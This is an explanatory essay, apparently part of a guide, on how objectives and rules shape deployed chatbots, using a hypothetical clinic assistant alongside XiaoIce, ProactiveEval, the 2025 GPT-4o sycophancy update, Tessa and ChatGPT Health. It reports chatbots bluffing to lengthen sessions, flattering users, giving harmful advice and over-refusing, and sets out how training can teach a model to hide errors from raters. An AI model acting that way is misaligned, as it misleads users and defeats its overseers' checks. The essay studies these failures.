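Developers can train a model to write high-scoring replies through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A clinic that rents its model can't do this, but it can have the model write five replies to each message and use software to score them and send the best. The scores cover only one turn ahead unless the software also simulates what the patient might write next.

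### Rewarding long conversations

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes social chat as a Markov decision process in which the objective is to maximize the expected number of conversation turns per session. By July 2018, XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, compared with 9 for conversations between people in the team's own study.

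Engineers optimised XiaoIce for that objective by trying changes on some of the users and comparing the results, mainly on session length and the number of active users. No algorithm learned the chatbot's whole policy from the objective. Triggers, some of them keywords and others trained classifiers, determined which of its skills would handle each message.

One component, the Topic Manager, steered conversations away from weak areas. At each turn, a classifier decided whether to change the subject, using three kinds of evidence:

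- XiaoIce had failed to produce a valid reply and had fallen back on a prewritten one.
- Its reply only repeated the user's words or added nothing new.
- The user's messages had become bland, such as "OK" or "go on".

A second program then ranked possible new topics, favouring those that were related to the conversation, fresh, popular, likely to interest this user, and often accepted by other users. The team trained both programs on 50,000 sessions with hand-labelled topics. In a one-month trial, the Topic Manager lengthened sessions in XiaoIce's general chat by an average of 0.5 turns.

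Two of the triggers detect something close to drift, since they fire when the system has little to say, but the user doesn't learn that. The fallback replies included "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which Zhou and colleagues preferred to "I don't know" because it kept the conversation going. In one published exchange, a user who didn't know a singer called the conversation boring and said he was going to bed. XiaoIce turned to one of the singer's songs, and the conversation continued.

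The objective also affected the training data. Annotators rated possible replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they would help to keep it going, and 2 if they would drive it forward. For a user with stomach pain, "Have you been drinking hot water?" got a 1 and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2. The scale didn't measure medical value, so a doctor would probably have ranked these replies differently.

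A small calculation shows why session length is a poor objective for the clinic. Suppose that each time the assistant refers a patient to the nurse, she leaves with probability 0.3, and each time it bluffs, she leaves with probability 0.1. If *q* is the probability of leaving, the expected length *L* is one turn plus, with probability 1 − *q*, another *L* turns:

*L* = 1 + (1 − *q*) × *L*, so *L* = 1/*q*

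Sessions last about 3.3 turns (1/0.3) when the system refers patients and 10 turns when it bluffs. Bluffing therefore scores better on the objective, even though no one told the system to mislead patients. Conversations often end after a referral because the referral has worked.

Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They averaged session length over one to six months, arguing that users tire of a chatbot that pads conversations with empty replies. They also added skills that shorten sessions by completing tasks quickly, expecting users to trust XiaoIce more and return.

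That works only if people return often enough after honest replies. Suppose patients who get referrals return until they have had five sessions, while those who get bluffs leave after two. The referrals produce about 17 turns in total and the bluffs produce 20. Patients who get referrals would need three times as many sessions as those who get bluffs to match that total. An average per session can miss even this difference in return visits, because people who leave for good have no later sessions to lower the average. Counting active users as well, as Zhou and colleagues did, helps to capture those departures. But a patient may never find out that a bluff was wrong, and so have no reason to leave.

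The clinic could instead add a bonus for referrals. If each turn earns one point, the bonus would have to exceed 6.7 points for a session with referrals to score higher than one with bluffs. The assistant might then refer patients who only wanted to know where to park, so the bonus should depend on whether the patient needed the referral.

XiaoIce also had limits that overrode its objective. Sessions timed out after 30 minutes to make users take a break, and if someone tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m., XiaoIce could suggest going to bed and returning in the morning. These limits protect people from an objective that rewards keeping them awake, but telling the clinic's patient in despair to come back in the morning would be dangerous.

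### Steering towards a target

Another kind of objective rewards a system for reaching a chosen topic or outcome. In target-guided conversation, the system is given a target and tries to move the conversation there naturally. It may go through intermediate topics or use a bridging sentence that links what the user has just said to the target. If a patient starts talking about her garden while choosing an appointment time, the assistant could write, "Would a morning appointment leave you the afternoon for the garden?"

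The same kind of link can lead a conversation away from the task. A user booking a flight to Miami might ask about its beaches, and the system can use Miami to return to the booking: "Your flight lands at noon, so you'd have the afternoon there. Shall I add a suitcase?"

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *ProactiveEval*, tested how well 22 language models can choose a target and guide someone to it. Their 328 test situations cover six domains, including recommendations, persuasion, following up on earlier conversations and helping with computer problems. The test has two parts:

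1. The model reads about a user and an event that gives it a reason to speak. It then proposes a target and the steps towards it. GPT-4o compares this plan with a reference plan and gives it up to 10 points.
2. The model receives a target and its steps, starts a conversation and has up to six turns to bring a simulated user to the target. GPT-4o plays the user, with low, medium or high agreeableness. It also scores the conversation out of 10 for effectiveness, personalisation, tone, engagement and naturalness.

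DeepSeek-R1 had the best plans, with an average score of 7.60, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at guiding users, with 9.01. Models that could write out their reasoning planned better when they did so, but most also guided users slightly less well. For example, Qwen3-235B's planning score rose from 6.43 to 6.81, while its guidance score fell from 8.55 to 8.36.

Liu and colleagues found that some reasoning models were pushier and put several steps, or even all, into their opening message. Some also revealed their plan by writing labels such as "sub-target 1" in the conversation. Reasoning did help some models win over the least agreeable users with longer, more personal advice.

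The scoring rules explain part of the result. Under "effectiveness", a model should guide the user step by step instead of giving everything in one turn, so a model that gets to the point loses marks. That may be sensible for a gentle change of habits, but a patient with chest pain needs to be told in the first sentence to call an ambulance.

Removing the target lowered guidance scores from 8.15 to 6.05 for the small Qwen 2.5 7B and from 8.92 to 7.98 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that the clinic should tell its model where to lead a conversation, not just that the conversation has drifted. But the judge still had the target when scoring, so a model that led the user somewhere else equally useful could have lost marks.

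These are 2025 models. GPT-4o wrote the test situations, played the user and judged the results. Human ratings of 50 sampled dialogues agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a weighted kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work that added a separate planner to a language model. The planner picks the next move, such as asking a question or making an offer, and the language model puts it into words. This design would suit the clinic because the clinic could restrict the planner to moves a nurse had approved and record each choice.

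*ProactiveEval* treats a user's low agreeableness as a difficulty for the model to overcome, but resistance may also mean that the target is wrong. If a patient twice ignores an invitation to return to discussing her appointment, the clinic's assistant should ask what she needs. Otherwise it could become more persuasive when it should stop steering.

### Training a model to stay on topic

Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate good replies, with the objective of making those replies more probable. If the model gives an example reply the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over all the examples.

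Sreedhar and colleagues used this approach for *CantTalkAboutThis*. To build the training set, they had GPT-4 Turbo:

1. invent 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as health, travel and banking;
2. write detailed instructions for an assistant in each scenario;
3. write two conversations per scenario that followed the instructions, which made 1,080 in total;
4. write five distractors for each conversation, meaning messages that try to lead the assistant off topic, and choose where to insert them.

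In the training examples, the assistant answers every distractor by repeating that it can only answer questions related to the scenario. The team made a second version of the dataset with Mixtral, a smaller open model. They left banking out of training and used it for the test. The table shows results on the distractors two experts wrote.

| Model | Off-topic messages turned away | On-topic messages answered |
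|---|---|---|
| 43B model before this training | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| 43B model, GPT-4 Turbo's conversations | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| 43B model, Mixtral's conversations | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B before this training | 16.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, Mixtral's conversations | 81.0% | 99.5% |

Both models improved greatly in a domain they hadn't trained on. This suggests that they learned to apply whatever instructions they received, so an operator wouldn't need to train a new model for each product. Mixtral's conversations made the 43B model stricter, and it also turned away more on-topic messages, possibly because Mixtral sometimes labelled such messages as distractors. The team filtered these out but may have missed some.

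The training didn't seem to harm other abilities. The 43B model's score on a separate test of rule-following rose from 0.50 to 0.69, and adding the conversations to another model's training slightly raised its general chat score.

But the test mainly measures refusal. It checks for phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario", so it could count a tactful return to the booking as a failure. Training a model to copy one fixed sentence also doesn't teach it to distinguish a stray question about beaches from a cry for help. The clinic would need training examples with different replies for each, including referrals to the nurse and the crisis line.

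An operator that rents its model can put NVIDIA's topic-control detector, trained on similar conversations, in front of the model. Special training is probably also less necessary now, since the best closed models of 2025 refused most single off-topic questions with only a system prompt.

### Scoring the answer as well as the refusal

A model that learns only when to refuse can answer or refuse depending on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model answered fully when asked in technical language for the settings needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light".

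Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the reply. During reinforcement learning, one model rates the reply's safety *s* from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

The model can get a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why it can't and offering a useful alternative. Before this stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

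Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores makes it harder for help to make up for leaving familiar ground, as it could under the clinic's reward above. If a clinician rates the advice to skip a blood thinner 0.1 for safety and a scorer rates it 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.09. A bare refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 gets 0.10, and a referral with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 gets 0.60. Multiplication doesn't remove every trade-off, though. If the advice were rated 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63, higher than the referral's.

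Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT about crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information, and another model graded the replies.

In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests. On plainly malicious requests, safety was similar overall but fell slightly for those about crime. Safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a safety warning the next one up.

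Human reviewers provide a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts, mostly on crime-related topics.

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | More helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / new method, otherwise the same | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

The helpfulness figures exclude ties. The new method also tended to make unsafe replies less harmful. On prompts about biological dangers, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

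These are OpenAI's own tests, and they cover neither medical advice nor suicidal users. The reward also applies to one reply at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a series of acceptable replies is leading a patient toward harm. Still, the clinic can borrow the idea that a good referral should score higher than a bare refusal.

Other researchers have the same aim. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method instead modifies the model's activations, keeping the refusal but steering the rest of the reply towards something constructive.

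### When user feedback rewards flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. The company hasn't published the weight it gave each reward, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.3 from user ratings, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9.

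| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.98 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.04 |

Once the weight passes 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest reply by the same margin as before.

OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline tests missed the problem and some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but good ratings in live trials persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The live trials used some of the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so they were a poor check on it. An operator should test a new objective with a measure that wasn't used in training.

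A patient at the clinic may well give a thumbs-up to "Yes, skip it" and a thumbs-down to "Please ask the nurse." She rates the reply within seconds, but the harm from a wrong answer could take days to appear.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This resembles the XiaoIce team's argument for measuring engagement over months, and it has a similar limit, since a measure of engagement would have counted Allan Brooks's weeks with ChatGPT as a success. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

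### Choosing between objectives and rules

Rules cover only the cases that someone thought of. The clinic's first scope statement had no rule for chest pain. An objective that rewards getting patients to the right help could produce a good reply without a specific rule, if the scorer recognises the danger. An objective can also balance several considerations, which helps when a request falls under more than one rule.

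Rules are easier to change than objectives. The clinic can add a sentence about chest pain in a minute, whereas a new reward may mean retraining the model, which can alter replies unrelated to chest pain. The GPT-4o update shows how hard such side effects are to foresee. Although XiaoIce has an objective, its designers wrote the policies for most of its task skills by hand to make its behaviour predictable.

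How predictably a rule works depends on where the clinic puts it. If the rule is in the system prompt, the model may not follow it, especially when other rules apply to the same request. If ordinary code adds the crisis line's number, the number will appear every time the distress detector fires, though the detector may still miss a patient in distress.

After a bad reply, the clinic can check whether a coded rule fired and whether the rule's wording was wrong. With a trained policy, it can read the reward's weights but can't tell from them why the model wrote a particular sentence. It has to rerun the conversation with small changes and see what alters the reply. One advantage of an objective for an auditor is that its weights show how much safety the designers would give up for more help, which a list of rules often leaves unstated.

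Most operators would be sensible to use an objective only to choose among replies that the rules allow. At the clinic, code would handle chest pain and signs of despair before any scoring, and it would discard every reply that advised a patient about her medicines. The system could then use the objective to choose among the remaining replies, such as a joke, a kind word or an offer to tell the nurse when a patient mentions needles.

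## When the designers do not know the domain

Every kind of steering described so far depends on the judgement of whoever writes the scope, picks the test questions, decides how bad a miss is and scores the replies. At the clinic, this may be an office manager who knows a lot about appointments but very little about blood thinners. Her ignorance can affect all of these decisions, as well as where the assistant sends people, and she is unlikely to notice because she doesn't know enough to see the mistakes.

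### Drawing the boundary by words

People who don't know a subject tend to recognise it by its vocabulary. HopeChat, a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, behaved as if it identified relevant questions the same way. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 50 questions drawn from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. HopeChat declined stalking and harassment questions that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. A woman whose ex-husband keeps appearing outside her office may never use the words "domestic violence", even though she is one of the people HopeChat is meant to help.

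The clinic could make a similar mistake by using medicine names to decide which messages to refer to the nurse. She would see "Should I skip my warfarin?" but not "Should I skip the little pink one?" A nurse would choose which messages to refer based on what could happen if the answer were wrong, so she would include both questions.

### Dangers nobody thought to test

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant to send her reminders to a new number. The assistant makes the change and texts a confirmation to the old number, as many businesses do. This behavior would pass any test the office manager is likely to write. But if the patient shares the old phone with a violent partner, he can see from the confirmation that she is hiding something. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* warns that technically correct advice can be unsafe when a model ignores who controls the device. Someone who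 works with abused patients would know to test for this.

A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Health how urgently patients should seek care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had offered an opinion, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct level of urgency.

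Half of the cases had a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health was right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

The last row produced the best-known finding. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from the team's hospital system, says the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But all 64 responses behind that figure came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the team tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), all 128 responses sent the patient to the emergency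 department.

So we can't tell from the study how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. But it does show that a tester's choice of emergencies can change the share missed from 0% to 52%. If the clinic's office manager listed emergencies to test, she would probably think of a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, and her test would find nothing wrong. A clinician is more likely to think of an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences while carbon dioxide builds up in his blood.

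The team also checked when a banner with the 988 crisis line's number appeared. A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 when he also gave normal test results. Few designers would think to check whether a normal blood count stops a suicide warning from appearing. This could easily happen at the clinic, where patients come for blood tests and may paste in the results.

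The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 test cases, which were seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts in two versions each. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in the press release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The results clearly show that the alerts were inconsistent, but the evidence that they were inverted is weaker. The banner appeared for one of the six versions in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The count covers only the banner, so a reply without one could still urge the patient to get help.

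The team ran these tests on three days in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the product since. The team also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels, but in an ordinary conversation it might have given more qualified advice, such as what to do if the asthma got worse.

### Rewarding what looks right

If the people who score replies can't recognise errors, an objective can teach the assistant to answer questions it should pass on. Suppose the clinic's assistant is right about medicines 60% of the time. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and a redirection is worth 0.2. The average value of answering is

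0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.0

A rater who recognises every error will therefore prefer the redirection. Now suppose the rater catches only a share *d* of the errors and gives the rest 1 point, because they look right. To this rater, the average value of answering is

0.6 + 0.4 × [(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−4)] = 1 − 2*d*

| Share of errors the rater catches | Apparent value of answering | What training favours |
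|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | Answering |
| 25% | 0.5 | Answering |
| 40% | 0.2 | Neither |
| 60% | −0.2 | Redirecting |
| 100% | −1.0 | Redirecting |

The rater who catches a quarter of the errors penalises every one she sees, but training on her scores still teaches the assistant to answer rather than redirect. Redirecting scores higher only if she catches more than 40% of the errors.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to see. Suppose the model learns to answer correctly in exactly the cases where the rater used to catch its errors. It is now right 70% of the time, and the rater can find nothing wrong, so answering appears to be worth 1.0 and the rater no longer has any reason to prefer a redirection. The true value of answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5.

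An operator that knows its raters catch only a quarter of errors can compensate by adjusting the scoring. In the original example, redirecting scores higher than answering if the penalty for each caught error is raised from 4 points to more than 7, or if a redirection is worth more than 0.5. But the operator needs an expert to find out what share of errors the raters miss, and that share changes as training removes the errors raters can see.

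A reply can score well on ordinary measures of quality and still be harmful. Tabassum and colleagues put 50 questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, HopeChat and Ruth. Depending on the model, 82–100% of the replies from the three general-purpose models explained why the advice would help, and 46–88% gave concrete steps. But across all five systems, 19.6% of the 250 replies contained advice that could increase danger or destroy evidence. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact. An objective that rewarded clear steps and good reasons could give such a reply a high score.

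### When reviewers can't see the fault

Operators often have lay people rate replies because experts cost more and are harder to find. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected both lay and expert ratings in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts, trackers and other devices to monitor, harass or control someone. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee.

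Experts checked 268 replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, mostly against guidance from organisations that support survivors, and found fault with 86% of the replies. Some advice was merely useless, such as using a VPN, which hides a device's network address, to deal with spyware already on the phone. Other replies were unsafe because they omitted a warning, and many did not mention, for example, that an abuser may become more aggressive when he loses access to an account.

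The 86% counts any fault, including an omission, so it isn't comparable with the 19.6% that Tabassum's team found. The 19.6% covers only damaging recommendations, and Tabassum's team tested newer models.

Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult that would be. Aimee received the highest average confidence rating, 2.35 out of 3, although the experts judged 74% of its replies unsafe, the highest share of the four. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between replies the experts considered perfect and the rest.

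The survey asked survivors whether they could follow the advice, and dangerous advice can be easy to follow, so this result doesn't show that they can't recognise dangerous advice. Only 22 of the replies were perfect by the experts' standards, so the test could also have missed a real difference. In their written comments, survivors raised the fear of escalation 72 times. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard with a spouse paying the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted it. Ratings alone would leave out this information, so an operator should also ask reviewers what might happen if someone followed the advice.

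### How Tessa changed

Knowing the domain at the start doesn't help if someone later changes the system without consulting the experts. Psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, funded the work. Tessa could send only replies the team had written in advance until 2022, when Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA says nobody told it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

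In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. Maxwell said this "might sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later.

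The advice would be normal on a fitness website, so a general-purpose filter for harmful content would probably let it through. A reviewer could recognize the harm only by knowing who was asking and how dieting advice affects people with this illness.

NEDA had already been warned in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder organisation showed it that Tessa was recommending fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. That wording soon disappeared. Cass says it was part of the prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Early in 2023, Cass corrected another unsuitable answer, which came from the generative feature. Both fixes dealt with particular wording, and Tessa stayed online.

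The clinic should have a clinician test its assistant again whenever the assistant changes, including when the supplier introduces a new model. Its contract should require the supplier to announce such changes in advance, and somebody at the clinic has to know to involve a clinician when an announcement arrives.

### Sending people to the wrong place

A redirection needs to send the user somewhere useful, and designers who don't know the domain may not know which services can help. Tabassum's team found that the chatbots rarely referred people to specialised support. When the chatbots did offer resources, they often gave reading material from organisations instead of hotlines, shelters or legal services.

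Even a real service may lack the right skills. The models in the study by Prakash and colleagues often recommended domestic violence organisations and legal help, which can provide emotional and legal support but may not know how to find spyware. Clinics that specialise in technology-facilitated abuse have that skill, but the team knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison. An operator would have to learn that these clinics exist and whether they can take its referrals.

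Sometimes an operator closes the service that would have been a better place to send users. NEDA was closing its helpline after more than 20 years when it began promoting Tessa, and its chief executive told volunteers that it would "begin to pivot" to the chatbot. She later said the two decisions were separate and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest Tessa could provide the same human connection. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a week after announcing the plan (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*), which left people looking for help with neither the helpline nor the chatbot.

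The clinic's own referral may also be wrong. The earlier examples send the blood thinner question to the clinic's nurse, which seems sensible to an office manager. The doctor who prescribed the medicine knows why the patient needs it and how dangerous it would be for her to miss a dose, but the nurse who takes the blood may not. If the nurse has to ask that doctor and the answer arrives on Friday afternoon, the patient has already had to decide for herself, yet the rater would still have given the redirection its 0.2 points.

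### Involving experts

Designers who don't know a domain can ask people who do. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies, rate the models' replies and comment on its general approach. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in live conversations by 65–80%, judged against its own written descriptions of good behaviour. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o reported a smaller improvement.

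| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations: fewer unsatisfactory replies than GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated tests: satisfactory replies, August → October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The rows use different conversations, and the clinicians compared the new model with a different older one, so their smaller numbers don't prove that OpenAI's other measures overstated the improvement. The low starting scores in the automated tests do need to be read with some caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its models were handling badly, and other language models graded the replies. Of the three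 measures, the clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that experts would find the new replies better.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies. If each clinician matches some ideal verdict with probability *q*, independently of the others, two clinicians will agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At the reported rates of agreement, *q* would be between about 82% and 87%.

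A clinician who caught 85% of errors would be far above the 40% needed in the example, but she would also mark 15% of good replies as wrong. On a subject where the assistant is right 98% of the time, with the same penalty of 4 points, her ratings would make answering appear to be worth only 0.18, slightly less than a redirection. Training on her ratings alone could therefore teach the assistant to redirect questions it handles well. If three such clinicians vote, the error rate falls to about 6% and answering appears to be worth 0.61. An operator that can afford experts should therefore have several of them rate each reply, at least for a sample.

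The scores of 91–97% in the automated tests measure how often the model followed OpenAI's written policy. Because clinicians disagree about a quarter of replies, the scores can't also measure how many clinicians would approve of each reply.

### Keeping disagreements on record

A majority vote helps when experts disagree because some of them have made a mistake. It is less useful when their views differ but are all reasonable, because it hides the minority's reasons. Suppose one nurse at the clinic would give a crisis line number to any patient who mentions not sleeping, and another would first ask the patient how she is. The clinic should record both views and each nurse's reasons. It still has to choose a rule, but it will know that there was a reasonable alternative and can revisit the decision.

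Ramaswamy and colleagues also accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in the other half of their cases, where both were reasonable, as with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than both in only 3 of 480 responses. But when the choice was between seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. If the physicians had allowed only one answer per case, the test would have counted reasonable advice as wrong and made this tendency harder to see.

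In the same cases, other people's opinions influenced the advice. When the patient mentioned, for example, that a friend had said it was nothing serious, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of borderline responses, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable. This could matter at the clinic, because patients often repeat what a relative has told them.

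### Writing expertise down

The clinic can't have a doctor read every reply, but it can have her, instead of the office manager, write the lists of what a reply must include or avoid. Such a list is called a rubric. For the question about skipping a blood thinner, it might say that the reply must:

- avoid telling her to take or skip the medicine;
- name someone who knows why she takes it;
- give a way to reach that person before the morning of the test;
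- say what to do if nobody answers in time.

A receptionist can check these points without knowing anything about blood thinners, though she probably would not have thought of the last one herself. If the rubric helps her catch 60% of bad replies instead of 25%, redirecting scores better under the example's objective.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health questions, uses rubrics on a large scale. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model checks replies against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency triage. ChatGPT Health still gave the asthma patient the wrong advice in 28 of 32 responses. A rubric can help only with the cases its writers include, and even experts will overlook some.

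How reliably a model applies a rubric depends on the criterion. Tabassum's team had three open models vote on each of 50 replies, then compared the results with labels that people had agreed on. The models matched 90% of the labels for relevance, 88% for whether the reply explained its advice and 82% for whether it gave usable steps. Computer scientists set these labels, so the results show that models can stand in for technically trained reviewers. The team left empathy, victim-blaming and the risk of escalation to human coders, two of whom had backgrounds in social work. Even these coders often disagreed about risk before they discussed their labels. The clinic could use a model to check whether a phone number is present and have a clinician judge whether the advice is safe.

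### Widening the scope on evidence

An operator can also limit the damage by starting with only the subjects it understands. The clinic would add a type of question only after a clinician had tested the answers.

How much evidence is needed depends on how serious a mistake is. With the example's values, answering is better than redirecting if more than 84% of answers are right, since 0.84 − 0.16 × 4 = 0.2, the value of redirecting. A clinician who marks 18 varied answers and finds no errors has shown that the system meets this standard at the usual 95% confidence level. If a wrong answer loses 99 points instead of 4, more than 99.2% of answers have to be right, and showing that takes 373 answers without an error. The office manager can do the arithmetic, but she needs the clinician to say whether a mistake loses 4 points or 99. The same is true of the threshold for stepping in.

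The questions must also be as varied as the ones patients will ask. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses on textbook emergencies did not show how it would handle the asthma attack.

A narrow scope also has drawbacks. HopeChat seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations partly because it avoided specific advice, and more than half of its replies contained no substantive technical guidance. Someone who gets nothing useful may try a worse source. If the clinic keeps a subject out of scope, it should track how many patients ask about it and whether they find help elsewhere.

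### Finding out what happened to people

Neither of the two studies of technology-facilitated abuse could measure what happened to people who followed the advice. Operators often can, and what they learn doesn't depend on how good the reply looked. When the clinic's nurse phones patients the assistant referred overnight, she could also ask those who had asked about medicines what they did with their tablets.

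Serious harm is usually too rare to measure this way. If one reply in 1,000 leads to an injury, the clinic has a 90% chance of seeing none in its first 100 calls. So it should also track common outcomes that come earlier, such as whether the patient spoke to the prescribing doctor before Friday. A doctor needs to choose these outcomes, because an office manager might count a quick, friendly conversation as a success. Patients who don't pick up the phone matter too, since some may be in hospital.

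### Helping non-experts supervise

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can check the work of a system that knows more than they do. One experimental design, sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts, with some form of help, try to get good answers from the model, and the experts then judge how well they did.

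The help can come from another model. In critique, it points out possible errors in the first model's answer. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the non-expert decides between them. Both methods rely on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding the error alone. A receptionist may not know that an answer about blood thinners is wrong, but she can check a sentence the critic quotes from the medicine's leaflet.

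The clinic could test this on 100 answers. One receptionist marks them alone, another marks them with a critic's help, and a doctor marks them without seeing either set of marks. If the doctor finds 40 errors, and the receptionist working alone caught 10 of them while the one with the critic caught 20, the critic has raised *d* from 0.25 to 0.5, which would be enough for the example's objective to favour redirecting. The clinic should try several receptionists in each condition, because one may be more careful than another.

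The clinic should also count the good answers that receptionists rejected because of the critic's output. A model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong conclusion, as the persuasive but harmful replies about abuse show. Critique helps least when both the answer and the leaflet lack the information that matters, such as the fact that a patient shares her phone with a violent partner.

### When the model knows more than its designers

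Today's models may have more medical knowledge than anyone in the clinic's office. If so, an office manager's rules might make the assistant worse, and the clinic could do better by letting the model decide what it can handle.

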